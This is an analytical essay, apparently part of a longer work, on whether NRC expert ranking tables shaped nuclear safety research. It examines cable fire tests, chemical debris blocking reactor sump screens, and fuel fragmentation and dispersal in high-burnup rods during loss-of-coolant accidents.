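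## Nuclear plant fires: from a ranking to a test programme

Fire research at US nuclear plants is a good case for checking whether ranking tables change which experiments get funded, because the NRC published a ranking of fire phenomena in 2008 and then paid for a large programme of cable fire tests. The closeness of the two in time and subject suggests that the ranking led to the tests, but does not prove it.

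But the NRC had wanted to understand cable fires for decades. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks around a cable opening, and the draught pulled the flame into the polyurethane seal. Candles had started such fires several times before, and workers had beaten them out with a flashlight, but this one burned for almost eight hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. It disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and many of those of another. *A Short History of Fire Safety Research* says that few plant designers had recognised fire as a significant threat to safe operation. The NRC's fire research dates from that year.

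### Seven experts and eight fires

Fire models are computer codes that predict how heat and smoke spread through a building. An NRC programme that tested them against experiments had indicated that they needed improvement, and the agency wanted advice on where to start. It asked Sandia National Laboratories to run a panel of seven fire scientists, four of whom had applied fire models to nuclear plants. The panel met three times, for three days each time. NRC's *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise for Nuclear Power Plant*, published in November 2008, reports their conclusions.

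The panel considered four main scenarios, two of which had three versions, so it worked through eight fires in all. Each had its own figure of merit:

| Fire | What the model should predict |
|---|---|
| Electrical cabinet in the main control room | When operators would have to leave |
| Slow fire in a cabinet of switchgear, the equipment that switches the plant's power | When a cable in a tray above the cabinets would fail |
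| The same slow fire | When a cable with a fire barrier, near the room's higher ceiling, would fail |
| Arcing fault, an explosive electrical failure, in a 4,000-volt switchgear cabinet | When the cable above the cabinets would fail |
| Pool of 53,000 litres of turbine oil | When control-room equipment behind a wall with a hole in it would fail |
| High-pressure spray of turbine oil | The same |
| The same oil pool | When the turbine building's steel would collapse |
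| Cable that ignites itself near the reactor containment | When the backup cables in a neighbouring tray would fail |

The panellists ranked importance individually and knowledge as a group. For knowledge, they considered how good the existing models were, whether data existed to provide inputs for the models and check them, and how hard it would be to get more data. This last judgement was meant to identify easy experiments.

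They could also rank an item's importance as "uncertain", meaning that it might matter and needed a sensitivity study or an experiment to explore it. Sandia's engineers sorted the results into four levels of priority. They put items of high importance and low knowledge in Level 1, and uncertain items in Level 3, below items of medium importance and low knowledge. This makes sense if most uncertain items turn out to be minor, but it delays the exploratory work that could identify the important ones.

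When the panellists split, the majority decided the level. Four of the seven ranked the production of carbon monoxide in the oil-pool fire high, because the gas could hamper early firefighting. The other three ranked it low, because firefighters would have breathing protection and the gas would not damage equipment. It went into Level 1, but would have dropped to Level 4 if one of the four had ranked it low. The Savannah River rule of keeping the highest disputed rank would have left it at the top either way.

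### The items at the top of the list

Several Level 1 items concerned burning cable trays. The panel wanted to know how fast flames travel along a tray, how much heat the tray releases, and whether burning plastic could drip and ignite the cabinets below. It judged models of flame spread along trays to be inadequate or missing. It ranked the fire's heat release rate (its power in kilowatts) as highly important in all the scenarios.

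Other Level 1 items had little to do with cables. For the control room, they included how well people would fight the fire and how a plastic grid ceiling would affect it. The panellists pointed out that a plant could simply take the ceiling down. A top-ranked item may therefore not deserve an experiment if removing the hazard is cheaper than studying it.

The panel was sure that the windows in the turbine building would break but unsure when, and the timing could change how the fire developed. The panel also ranked the heating of the steel high in importance, but the steel stayed out of Level 1 because the panel considered the models and data adequate, largely thanks to research since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

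The panel ranked the effect of sprinklers as important for the oil pool fire but not for the oil spray fire, because it did not expect them to work against a spray. A reader who saw only the low rank could conclude that sprinklers mattered little in the spray fire, and miss the panel's view that this safeguard would probably fail.

### Burning cables, from milligrams to full trays

The cable tests ran under the name CHRISTIFIRE, mainly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NRC's *Cable Heat Release, Ignition, and Spread in Tray Installations During Fire (CHRISTIFIRE)*, published in July 2012, covers the first phase, from October 2008 to June 2010. It dealt with horizontal trays and used five kinds of test:

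| Apparatus | What burned | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-calorimeter | 5 mg of jacket or insulation | Heat of combustion and the temperature at which the plastic decomposes |
| Tube furnace | Metre-long pieces of cable | Gases and soot |
| Cone calorimeter | A 10 cm square of cables | Heat release per unit area |
| Radiant panels | Cables in one 1.2 m tray | Heat release per unit area |
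| Full-scale stack | Three to seven loaded trays | Total heat release and fire spread |

The small tests were separate-effects tests, and the tests on stacks were integral tests. Small-scale results had been a poor guide to full size in the downcomer experiments, but the cable tests agreed much better across scales on heat release per unit area. Cables with thermoset insulation, which chars, released roughly 100 to 200 kW per square metre, and those with thermoplastic insulation, which melts, released 200 to 300 kW. The cable whose plastic decomposed at the lowest temperature in the 5 mg test also burned most readily at every larger scale.

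The small tests could not show whether a fire would spread along a tray. In many of the 26 full-scale tests, the fire burned upwards in a V shape and spread no further sideways. In one test it spread to the left but not to the right, because the laboratory's unevenly laid-out air ducts created a breeze of about 0.1 metres per second. Air moves at least that fast in any industrial building, so the experimenters planned to study the effect in later phases. The fire panel's Level 1 items had included flame spread but not draughts, so the breeze is a modest example of what an integral test can reveal.

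### What changed in the fire models

The guidance that analysts used before these tests was based on little experimental evidence. Its rule for how a fire climbs from tray to tray came from a single experiment at Sandia in July 1977, and its rate of spread along a tray came from a general formula rather than from cable fires. Most standard cable tests did not help because they recorded only whether a cable passed or failed.

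NIST combined the existing guidance with the new measurements in a simple model called FLASH-CAT. The fire reaches successive trays at intervals of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 minutes. It then spreads sideways at 0.3 mm per second on thermoset cables or 0.9 mm per second on thermoplastic ones. Each burning square metre releases 150 kW or 250 kW respectively until the fuel is gone. The earlier guidance had not covered how long this takes, but a rough estimate is:

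burning time ≈ (mass of plastic per m² × fraction that burns × heat of combustion) / heat release rate per m²

For illustration, take a tray that holds 10 kg of plastic per square metre. The model uses a heat of combustion of 16 MJ/kg for all cables and assumes that 75% of thermoset plastic burns. A thermoset tray then releases 10 × 0.75 × 16 = 120 MJ per square metre, which lasts 800 seconds at 150 kW, or about 13 minutes. In a thermoplastic tray all the plastic burns, so it releases 160 MJ and lasts about 11 minutes at 250 kW. (This ignores the time the fire takes to build up and die down.)

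When NIST compared the model with the 26 full-scale tests, the predicted heat release rate was between one and two times the measured one. The model usually predicted too much heat because it assumes the fire spreads until all the cable has burned. It also assumes the fire always climbs, but with trays 45 cm apart the fire did not reach the top of the stack. In another test, the cables lay so close together that technicians had to open gaps to let the flames through.

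The change to fire modelling was therefore fairly small. NIST kept the recommended spread rates and the timing of the climb, and the NRC treated the tests as confirmation of its existing method. The experiments provided better-supported values for heat release. They also suggested that the guidance's heat thresholds for igniting cables might be too low, but the experimenters wanted more tests before proposing new ones.

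### Whether the ranking led to the cable tests

The reasons the first-phase report gives for the tests are the Browns Ferry fire, the shortage of data that a model could use, and the need to reduce uncertainty in fire risk analyses. The 2008 ranking is not among its reasons or its references. The reasons it gives would have justified the programme even if the panel had never met.

The ranking could still have influenced the plan informally. Kevin McGrattan of NIST advised the panel as a technical expert and later became the first author of the cable report. David Stroup was an NRC project manager for both projects. Sandia completed the panel's manuscript in December 2007, ten months before the period that the cable report covers. So the people planning the tests almost certainly knew what the panel had said, but it may not have changed their minds, because they may already have held the same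 views.

The overlap in subject between the ranking and the tests doesn't settle the question either, because a planner guided only by the Browns Ferry fire would probably have chosen much the same subjects. The tests measured flame spread, heat release, soot and acid gases, all of which the panel had put in Level 1 for at least one fire. They did not involve electrical cabinets, sprinklers or windows, which were also in Level 1.

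The panel's ranks also don't explain why cables came first. The panel thought new data on sprinklers and large oil pools would be easy to obtain, but gave data on flame spread along cable trays only a medium rank for feasibility. According to the cable report, the work began with horizontal trays because virtually every compartment of a plant has them. A table drawn up for one fire has no column for how common that fire's ingredients are across the plant, although this matters a good deal in dividing a research budget.

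Better evidence would be a test plan written before the ranking and a later revision that cites the ranking as the reason for the change. The reason for the second phase of the cable tests is better documented. The first-phase report notes that its tests burned only open trays, and that heat trapped under a ceiling or in a duct could make a fire spread faster. McGrattan and Bareham (2013), in *Cable Heat Release, Ignition, and Spread in Tray Installations During Fire (CHRISTIFIRE)*, then report tests with trays 30 cm below a ceiling and in a vertical channel.

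### Arcing faults and aluminium

The study of arcing faults, in which an electrical arc rapidly releases heat, vaporised metal and mechanical force, also began with events at plants. The 2008 panel included an arcing fault among its eight fires and received information on a real one that occurred at the San Onofre plant in 2001. Its Level 1 items included the blast, the ignition of nearby materials, the spread of the fault to neighbouring cabinet sections, and whether smoke detectors would survive. The panel also lowered its rating of the models for the cabinet fire itself from medium to low, because the arc made the start of the fire uncertain.

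None of these items mentions which metal the electrical parts contain. The NRC later identified aluminium as a possible problem. Analysts assume that an arcing fault damages everything within a surrounding volume called the zone of influence. According to the NRC, recent tests and a review of operating experience indicated that this zone might be larger for cabinets with aluminium components than in the agency's guidance.

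One likely reason is that hot aluminium reacts with oxygen and gives off more heat. Based on standard chemical data, completely oxidising a kilogram of aluminium releases about 31 MJ, roughly twelve times as much as a kilogram of copper. *Structural Effects Caused by High Energy Arcing Faults at Nuclear Power Plants* (Tsuchino, Turner and Matsuda, 2019) includes this oxidation energy in its account of current research.

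The 2008 panel had listed the initial release of energy in its arcing scenario, and aluminium would fall under that heading. But the heading alone would have given an experimenter no particular reason to compare aluminium with copper. A list can therefore include the right phenomenon but omit the variable that a test needs to change. This is more likely when entries are broad, and the panel had moved to shorter lists with broader entries after its first scenario.

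The NRC later held an international ranking exercise on arcing faults alone, documented in *An International Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Expert Elicitation Exercise* (Hamburger, 2018). A committee that reviews the quality of NRC research judged the project satisfactory. That judgement reflects well on how the panel worked, but it does not show that the ranks match experimental results.

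The NRC again gives reasons for the arcing research other than the ranking. In the proceedings of a workshop on arcing, it says the research was needed because of recent fire events and operating experience. The research plan also supports the NRC's review of a proposed generic issue, meaning a safety problem that could affect many plants. That review could have led to tests whatever rank a panel gave the aluminium question.

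Later work did treat aluminium as a separate case. Taylor and LaFleur (2022) modified an existing arc-flash model to calculate the energy and the zone of influence for faults involving aluminium. A working group from NRC and EPRI (the Electric Power Research Institute) relied mainly on an informal survey of expert judgement to estimate what it takes to damage a cable. Confirming that aluminium enlarges the zone requires measuring the damage from similar faults in similar cabinets that differ only in the metal.

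Even a clear result from such tests would show little about how well a panel can predict which effects matter. The NRC traced the concern about aluminium to tests and operating experience, and a panel that ranks an effect high after experiments have exposed it is recording what others found.

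## Chemical debris in reactor sumps: an effect left out of the research plan

Research on the emergency sumps of pressurised water reactors had a wider gap than the arcing research, where the panel's list at least had a heading that covered aluminium. The NRC had recognised since 1979 that debris from a pipe break might block the emergency cooling water. In 2003 its outside advisers objected that researchers had not considered whether the water could react with materials in the building to create new debris. Later tests showed that it could, and that this new debris could obstruct the flow much more than the same amount of ordinary debris.

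### How debris can block the cooling water

NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Evaluation of Chemical Effects*, published in February 2009, describes an accident in which a pipe breaks and a jet of steam and water strips insulation, paint and concrete from nearby surfaces. Sprays in the containment, the building around the reactor, wash this debris onto the floor, where it mixes with the escaping water. Emergency pumps cool the core with borated water from a storage tank, but after a large break the tank runs out in about 20 minutes. The pumps then draw water from the sump at the bottom of the containment, cool it in a heat exchanger and return it to the reactor. For planning purposes, this recirculation has to work for 30 days.

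A screen over the sump keeps debris out of the pumps. As debris builds up on the screen, the water loses more pressure passing through it (head loss). If the pressure at the pump inlet falls too far, the pumps no longer work properly. In an industry survey, the volume of debris reaching the screen ranged across plants from almost nothing to about 96 cubic metres, with an average of about 20.

A rough formula shows why the type of debris matters as well as the amount. For slow flow through a porous bed, the pressure drop is proportional to the speed of the water and the thickness of the bed. If a flow *Q* and a debris volume *V* spread evenly over a screen of area *A*, then

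pressure drop ≈ *r* × (*Q*/*A*) × (*V*/*A*) = *rQV*/*A*²

where *r* is the resistance of the bed material. Engineers can estimate *V* by listing what a jet would knock loose. A precipitate, meaning a solid that forms out of solution, can fill the gaps between fibres and raise *r* sharply while adding little to *V*. An estimate that covers only the volume of debris can then be far too low.

### What the earlier research covered

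The NRC first resolved the question of sump blockage in October 1985, according to *Issue 191*, the agency's history of the problem. Research on boiling water reactors then revealed phenomena and failure modes that the NRC had not considered in that resolution, and experience at plants pointed to more sources of debris, such as failing paint. The NRC reopened the question for pressurised water reactors as Generic Safety Issue 191, which it gave a high priority in 1998.

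Expert panels drew up ranking tables for this work. *Final report, BWR drywell debris transport Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)* followed an NRC demand that owners of boiling water reactors prevent early blockage of their strainers. Another panel ranked the phenomena that move debris across the containment floor of a pressurised water reactor.

The second table led to experiments, and the link is better documented than in the cable-fire case. *Transport Characteristics of Selected PWR LOCA Generated Debris* (Maji, Marshall and colleagues, 2000) explains that Los Alamos National Laboratory combined the table with flow calculations to decide which processes governed the movement of debris. Experimenters at the University of New Mexico then studied those processes in a water channel about 6 m long. For example, they measured how fast the water had to flow before scraps of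 insulation slid along the floor, and how quickly the scraps sank.

The laboratory's list of governing processes did include some chemistry, namely the destruction of debris by "chemical effects". The list doesn't show whether the panel also considered the formation of new solids, so it would be wrong to blame the ranking table for the omission. But the entry led experimenters to study how debris breaks up. They dropped pieces of calcium silicate insulation into a cylinder of water and found that the rate at which the pieces dissolved depended strongly on temperature. Dissolution matters in a study of transport because it leaves fewer pieces to reach the screen.

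Maji and colleagues also looked for combined effects by adding calcium silicate dust to fibreglass, and found that the dust did not change how the fibreglass sank or tumbled. This was a sensible check on transport, but it could not have shown what the calcium would do after it dissolved.

### Gel from Three Mile Island

In February 2003, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that advises the NRC, raised the concern that reactions between the cooling water and exposed materials could create new kinds of debris or change how known debris blocks a screen (NRC, *Peer Review of GSI-191 Chemical Effects Research Program*, 2006). As evidence, the committee cited gelatinous material from the containment water at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979.

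This evidence was weak. According to the NRC's report on chemical effects, a large amount of Susquehanna River water had leaked into the containment and mixed with the reactor coolant. Workers also took the samples about five months after the accident, which gave solids much longer to form than the 30 days of most concern. Nobody has been able to determine how far the finding applies to an ordinary pipe break.

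The committee was still right to raise the question, because a cheap experiment could show whether the effect deserved more attention. Los Alamos ran a small study and, in some tests, added nitrates of aluminium, zinc or iron to the water. The tests showed that gel could form and cause a large pressure drop across a bed of fibres. Because the experimenters had added the dissolved metal, the study did not show that enough metal would dissolve in a real accident. A panel of outside reviewers recommended testing representative amounts of many containment materials together.

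### Five tests of 30 days

The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute paid for these five integral tests, which ran from 2004 to August 2005. Each test lasted 30 days and represented conditions at a different group of plants. The experimenters used plant surveys to choose the metals, concrete and insulation, and kept the water at 60°C.

The tests differed mainly in insulation and in buffer, the chemical that makes the acidic emergency water alkaline so that radioactive iodine stays dissolved. The insulation was either all fibreglass or 80% calcium silicate and 20% fibreglass. That share of calcium silicate was higher than at any plant in the survey, where the average was 7% and the maximum 59%, but the mix in the debris from one break can differ from the mix in the whole building.

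| Test | Buffer | What the experimenters found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium hydroxide | Severe corrosion of aluminium; aluminium hydroxide without a crystal structure formed as the water cooled |
| 2 | Trisodium phosphate | Deposits similar to calcium phosphate in the fibreglass |
| 3 | Trisodium phosphate | Calcium phosphate in the water within an hour |
| 4 | Sodium hydroxide | Almost no corrosion of aluminium; some aluminium-based deposits in the fibreglass |
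| 5 | Sodium tetraborate | Aluminium hydroxide as in test 1 |

On the eighth day of test 3, the flow meter stopped because calcium silicate and calcium phosphate had jammed its turbine. The failure suggested that these solids could interfere with machinery beyond the screen.

Tests 1 and 4 differed only in their insulation. In test 4, the calcium silicate released silica into the water, and the silica coated the aluminium and protected it from corrosion. In test 3, which used a phosphate buffer, calcium from the same kind of insulation helped form a new solid. A panel that gave calcium silicate a single importance rank would therefore have had to average a protective effect and a harmful one.

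The constant temperature was a simplification. Containment temperatures are above 127°C when recirculation starts and fall below 63°C after 30 days. A computer study had predicted that the hot early stage would have a negligible effect on the later chemistry. But the aluminium hydroxide appeared when the water cooled, and in a plant the water would also cool each time it passed through the heat exchanger. The 2006 panel listed the formation of solids in the heat exchanger as a separate phenomenon.

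### How much material it takes

The five tests showed that new solids could form but did not measure how well they blocked a screen. Park, Kasza and colleagues (2006), in *Chemical Effects Head-Loss Research In Support of Generic Safety Issue 191*, did this at Argonne National Laboratory by pumping water through beds of debris. The NRC's report gives these thresholds from their work and from follow-up tests, where one part per million (ppm) is about a milligram per litre:

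| Buffer | Dissolved element | Effect on the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Trisodium phosphate | Calcium | Significant pressure drop above 25 ppm |
| Sodium hydroxide | Aluminium | Significant pressure drop possible at 100 ppm, even with no visible precipitate |
| Sodium tetraborate | Aluminium | None of significance at 50 ppm; measurable above 70 ppm |

Half a gram of calcium silicate insulation per litre of water was enough to exceed the calcium threshold within a few hours. At that concentration, 25 ppm of calcium is only 5% of the insulation's mass. If all of that calcium turned into calcium phosphate, it would make about 65 mg per litre, and more than half of that mass would come from the buffer. Counting only the debris from the pipe break would leave out the buffer's contribution.

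Calcium phosphate caused little pressure drop on its own because it did not form a continuous layer across the screen. It had a large effect only when other debris was there to catch it. An experimenter who tested the precipitate on a bare screen could have concluded it was harmless.

These thresholds don't transfer directly to a plant. Park and colleagues ran most of their tests with water approaching the screen at 3 cm per second, 3 to 10 times as fast as they expected in plants with large screens. By the formula above, the same bed in such a plant would cause a third to a tenth of the pressure drop. With sodium tetraborate, large pressure drops occurred only at aluminium concentrations much higher than the researchers expected in plants.

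Other evidence suggests that the thresholds may be too high. In a later Argonne study, a ready-made aluminium precipitate equivalent to only 5 ppm of dissolved aluminium immediately caused a significant pressure drop. It looked different from the precipitates in the earlier tests, and the laboratory did not establish which better represented a real accident.

### What tests of single materials could not show

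The nuclear industry instead tested materials mostly one at a time. It sorted the contents of the containment into 15 classes and chose one material from each of the 10 classes that it presumed could cause chemical effects. Experimenters dissolved each material separately and measured what entered the water, mainly aluminium, silicon and calcium. They then tried to make precipitates from single materials and a few pairs.

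Testing the materials separately covered a wider range of temperature and acidity than the five integral tests, and the precipitates were broadly consistent with theirs. But a test of aluminium alone can't show that silica from a neighbouring material will protect it. Testing pairs helps, but 15 classes of material already make 105 pairs, before varying the buffer or the temperature.

Even the simple tests were hard to reproduce. The Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses in Texas repeated some of them for the NRC and saw no precipitate settle in up to 85 days, although the industry's experimenters had seen precipitates with the same materials and conditions. The centre did not filter its solutions or pump them through a bed of debris, so it may have missed solids too fine to see.

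The centre also tried to predict the results of the five tests with commercial chemistry codes, but these did not fill the gap either. The codes assume that a mixture has reached equilibrium, its final stable state, and they can be quite inaccurate if it has not. Analysts got a better match to the known results by stopping the codes from forming any solid that had not appeared in the tests, but this would not help predict a solid that appears only under other conditions.

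The integral tests had the opposite weakness, because they covered only five sets of conditions, too few to extrapolate from. They showed that silica can protect aluminium, but not how much silica a plant would need. They did identify which interactions were worth isolating, and Los Alamos and Argonne then ran narrower experiments to study the aluminium chemistry and measure the pressure drops.

The committee contributed earlier, by proposing an effect that the existing plan had no test for. Chemical debris had been the missing term in the variance sum, and the proposal made it something experimenters could measure. The committee could not have predicted from the gel at Three Mile Island that the same insulation would be harmful with one buffer and beneficial with another.

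### The ranking of 2006

The NRC next asked five outside experts to review this research and then, between March and June 2006, to rank the chemical phenomena left unresolved. The NRC chose the experts from 17 candidates so that no single discipline would dominate. They included a geochemist, a corrosion specialist and a Dow Chemical expert on industrial filtration. Only one needed to have experience of nuclear plants.

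The panel divided the 30 days into five phases and brainstormed the phenomena in each. Its lists have 11 entries for the first 30 seconds, 24 for the period up to 20 minutes, 31 for the rest of the first day, 41 for the period up to day 15 and one for the remaining 15 days. The panel usually listed a phenomenon only in the phase where it first occurs, so the single entry in the last list doesn't mean that little happens late in the accident.

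Each expert ranked importance by whether a phenomenon would help to clog the screen, affect equipment beyond it, reduce cooling of the core or weaken structures. The NRC then sorted the phenomena into four categories:

| Category | Importance | Effect on emergency cooling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Significant | Known | Acidity of the water as the buffer dissolves |
| II | Significant | Not well known | Mix of insulation in the debris |
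| III | Potentially significant | Not well known | Effect of radiation on how strongly the water oxidises metal |
| IV | Not significant | Not applicable | Corrosion of materials above the water |

The experts disagreed strongly about some of the effects, which the average scores do not show. Deposits on the fuel averaged 2.1 out of 3 for importance, close to a medium rank, but two of the five experts ranked them high, two ranked them low and one put them between medium and high. The experts also disagreed on how well engineers understood the deposits. Three called them known, one partially known and one unknown.

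Most disagreements arose because someone had misunderstood a definition or overlooked background information, and discussion resolved them. Others were technical, such as one expert's worry that droplets from the broken pipe could evaporate into a highly corrosive mist of boric acid. The other experts thought the mist would last about a minute and affect only a small area, mostly above the water.

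The NRC reports that when an expert ranked a phenomenon high and the others disagreed, the expert never persuaded them to raise their ranks. The agency still kept phenomena that only one expert had ranked high for further consideration, much as the Savannah River organisers had kept disputed items.

One such item was biological growth in the debris on the screen. One expert ranked it high and two ranked it low, but the later scoping study placed it among the more influential topics.

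### A list that was not meant to be complete

The experts identified over 100 phenomena, but the NRC's report warns readers not to treat the results as comprehensive. The panel took earlier findings as its starting point and did not rank them again. For example, it considered what could speed up or slow down the corrosion of aluminium, but did not reassess whether that corrosion was important. A reader who used the table as a complete list could therefore miss some of the best-established effects.

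This warning was easy to overlook. A month later, the foreword to NRC's *Evaluation of Chemical Effects Phenomena in Post-LOCA Coolant* described the purpose of the same exercise as "a comprehensive evaluation" of possible chemical effects.

The panel also missed phenomena within its remit. In their individual reviews of the research, members raised some that had not come up in the ranking exercise, and the NRC added the four most significant in a separate table. One was that radiation could turn nitrogen from the air into nitric acid and make the water more acidic, despite the buffer. Another was that old concrete and different metal alloys might corrode or dissolve at different rates from the test samples. The same people raised both sets of concerns, so the first list did not include everything they knew.

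### From 41 phenomena to larger strainers

Forty-one of the phenomena had been ranked as highly significant by at least one expert. NRC staff judged that some of these would improve the cooling and others would make no difference, which left about 16 that could harm it. They merged these 16 or so into ten topics, which they sent to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for a scoping study.

The laboratory relied on published research and cautious calculations. It judged that interactions between organic materials, such as lubricants and paint, and inorganic solids would affect emergency cooling the most, followed by the effect of radiation on metal corrosion, biological growth, and borate salts drying on hot fuel. It considered ageing concrete and differences between alloys minor. Calvin Delegard, a member of the 2006 panel, co-wrote the study, so the results are not an independent check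 on the panel's ranks.

The NRC said the study resolved all but a few of the 16 issues. It acknowledged in its foreword that plant owners' evaluations did not explicitly address the remaining issues, though the owners had meant their methods to be cautious. NRC staff would assess these issues and document how they had settled them.

The main remedy, modifying the sump strainers, was already under way before the panel met. In September 2004 the NRC asked plant owners to evaluate their sumps. A year later, owners had committed to modifying the strainers at all but three plants, which had already modified theirs within the previous five years. The 2006 ranking therefore can't have prompted that decision, though it may have influenced how owners and NRC staff assessed the new equipment.

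Closing the issue took another 14 years. From 2012, owners could choose among several ways to resolve it. Those with little fibrous insulation could show that less than 15 grams of fibre per fuel assembly would reach the core. Others could do more testing or use a risk analysis. In July 2019 the NRC concluded that all affected owners had done enough to prevent blockage by installing larger strainers, and closed the issue. The NRC's history does not separately explain how staff settled the questions about organic materials, radiation and biological growth.

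A larger strainer can give enough margin to cover effects that no panel has listed, provided the debris spreads out over it and the unknown effect is not too large. By the formula above, doubling the area cuts the pressure drop to a quarter, and a tenfold increase cuts it to a hundredth, whatever mixture of fibre, gel or bacteria makes up the bed.

A larger strainer doesn't protect against debris that passes through it and collects in the core. The NRC's history describes these in-vessel effects as an open issue at many plants, and an owner can't enlarge the gaps between fuel rods as easily as they can enlarge a strainer.

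## High-burnup fuel: one list drawn up in 2001 and another in 2024

The sump research plan left out chemical debris, but for heavily used fuel, experts did list the effect that later caused concern. During a loss-of-coolant accident, the fuel can crumble and spill out of its tube. An NRC panel voted on parts of this process in 2001. A test in Norway produced it on an unexpected scale in 2006, and a second panel focused entirely on it in 2023 and 2024. This history gives some idea of whether experts can list a phenomenon and still rank it too low.

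### How fuel gets out of its tube

Burnup is the energy that fuel has produced per tonne of uranium, measured in gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t). A tonne that produces 40 megawatts for 1,550 days, a little over four years, reaches 62 GWd/t. In 2001 that was the highest average burnup that US regulators permitted for any fuel rod.

NRC's *Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs) for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2001) explains that the burnup limit had risen beyond the range of the evidence. When the agency set its cooling criteria in the 1970s, 40 GWd/t counted as high burnup and the data went no further. Regulators thought they could extrapolate somewhat. By the mid-1980s, researchers had found structural changes in more heavily used pellets and faster corrosion of the cladding, and extrapolation no longer looked safe.

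When a pipe breaks, the pressure outside the fuel rods falls below the gas pressure inside them. At about 800°C the cladding swells and soon bursts. Fuel pellets can break into small pieces (fragmentation), the pieces can slide into the swollen part of the cladding (relocation), and some can escape through the rupture (dispersal). Escaped fuel could obstruct the flow of cooling water and make it harder to remove decay heat in the long term.

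Relocation matters even if no fuel escapes, because it concentrates heat in the swollen region, where the cladding is thinnest. Bales, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Research on Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, and Dispersal at High Burnup*, a letter by NRC research staff, report that relocated pieces fill 60% to 85% of the tube's cross-section there. If the pellets originally filled the tube and its diameter grows by 40%, the cross-section grows by a factor of 1.4², or 1.96. Each centimetre of the swollen region then holds between 0.60 × 1.96 ≈ 1.2 and 0.85 × 1.96 ≈ 1.7 times as much fuel as before, and gives off proportionally more decay heat.

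### The votes of 2001

The panel had 22 members from reactor vendors, utilities, universities and laboratories in several countries. Earlier panels of six to eight people could usually agree on a single rank by discussion. This panel was too large for that, so members voted, each only on items they had a firm opinion about. Most items received four to seven votes.

The figure of merit was whether the cladding would fragment, which the panel judged by its peak temperature and oxidation. Members assumed a burnup of 62 GWd/t and then considered whether each importance rank would change at 75. They drew up four tables, two for calculations and two for experiments, so relocation and dispersal appear several times:

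| Table | Item | Importance votes (high / medium / low) | Knowledge votes (known / partially known / unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the whole plant | Fuel relocation | 0 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 5 |
| Analysis of a fuel rod | Fuel relocation | 1 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| Integral tests | Effect of relocation on temperature | 3 / 3 / 1 | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| Integral tests | Time of relocation, measured during the test | 2 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 6 / 1 |
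| Integral tests | Fuel dispersal, measured during the test | 0 / 5 / 2 | 0 / 3 / 3 |
| Integral tests | Relocation, bonding and dispersal, examined after the test | 7 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 2 |

To pick out priorities, the panel turned the votes into a score from 0 to 100:

importance ratio = 100 × (H + M/2) / (H + M + L)

H, M and L are the numbers of high, medium and low votes. The knowledge ratio is calculated the same way from the numbers of known, partially known and unknown votes. The panel flagged an item if its importance was above 75 and its knowledge below 75. In the whole-plant table, relocation had the lowest possible knowledge score, 0, but it was not flagged because its importance was only 100 × (0 + 1)/6 ≈ 17.

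The panel gave four of the 62 items in that table a knowledge score of zero, meaning that engineers hardly understood them. It flagged one of the four, the wetting of the grids that hold the rods apart, but ranked the other three mostly low in importance.

The recorded reason for the low votes on relocation was its small, local effect on the plant analysis. According to the same entry, however, relocation could make the burst section the limiting one, meaning the section that determines the result. This undercuts the reason given, because a peak temperature is always a local quantity.

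Members considering integral tests saw more danger. Three ranked the effect on temperature high because hot spots could change how the cladding swelled, oxidised and became brittle. Those who ranked it medium thought it mattered less at high burnup, where the fuel tends to bond to the cladding. Their view was plausible but had the trend backwards, since Bales and colleagues conclude that fragmentation and the potential for dispersal increase with burnup.

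All seven voters wanted experimenters to look for relocated and dispersed fuel after each integral test. The panel thought this might be the only way to measure a potentially significant effect. It also wanted the tests to use high-burnup rods, partly so that experimenters could discover unrecognised phenomena. That purpose differs from filling a known gap, and an ordinary row in a ranking table can't record it.

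The panel also outlined a separate-effects test in which experimenters would burst a high-burnup rod and see where the fuel went. Three of four voters rated measuring the size of the dispersed pieces as highly important, and later programmes did this with stacks of sieves. But the working group ranked this kind of test last of the six it considered, behind tests of oxidation, sudden cooling and the strength of the cladding. In a companion report, *Implications From the Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)*, NRC staff then suggested research based on the panel's work.

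### The Halden and Studsvik tests

The NRC document of 2001 lists integral tests in Norway's Halden reactor as already planned, so the ranking did not prompt them. Between 2005 and 2017, the Halden Reactor Project ran 13 of these tests on fuel from commercial power stations. The test that changed the field, IFA-650.4, took place in 2006 and used a short rod with an average burnup of 92.3 GWd/t.

Experimenters had seen relocation before, and in tests at Argonne National Laboratory a rod with a local burnup of 64 GWd/t had lost about one pellet's worth of fuel. But they had made little effort to measure relocation or fuel loss. After IFA-650.4, in which a significant amount of fuel moved and escaped, laboratories in several countries redirected their accident research toward burnups above 50 GWd/t and designed experiments to capture the escaping fuel.

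The NRC paid for six further tests at the Studsvik laboratory in Sweden:

| | Halden, IFA-650.4 | Studsvik, 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Burnup of the test rods | 92.3 GWd/t | 72 to 78 GWd/t in four tests, about 60 in two |
| Source of heat | Low nuclear power in the rod, with electric heaters around it | Infrared furnace outside the rod |
| Rate of heating | 2 to 6°C per second across the Halden series | 5°C per second |
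| Peak cladding temperature | 800 to 1,200°C across the Halden series | Target of 950 or 1,185°C |

Bales and colleagues consider the cladding temperatures and coolant conditions in both programmes reasonably close to those in a real accident. A separate analysis found that nuclear and furnace heating should produce similar temperature profiles across the pellet, so using a furnace is less of a drawback than it may seem.

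Other differences make it hard to predict from these tests how much fuel a reactor would lose. The Halden rod had a higher burnup than any pellet would reach under current plans. If the limit rose to an average of 75 GWd/t per rod, the most heavily used pellets would reach about 84. At Studsvik, the gas pressure was probably at the high end of the range for rods at the end of their life. The experimenters also bent the rods until they broke, turned the halves upside down and shook them, and significant amounts of fuel came out at various stages. The total therefore depends on both what would escape through a rupture and how easily loose pieces fall from a broken rod.

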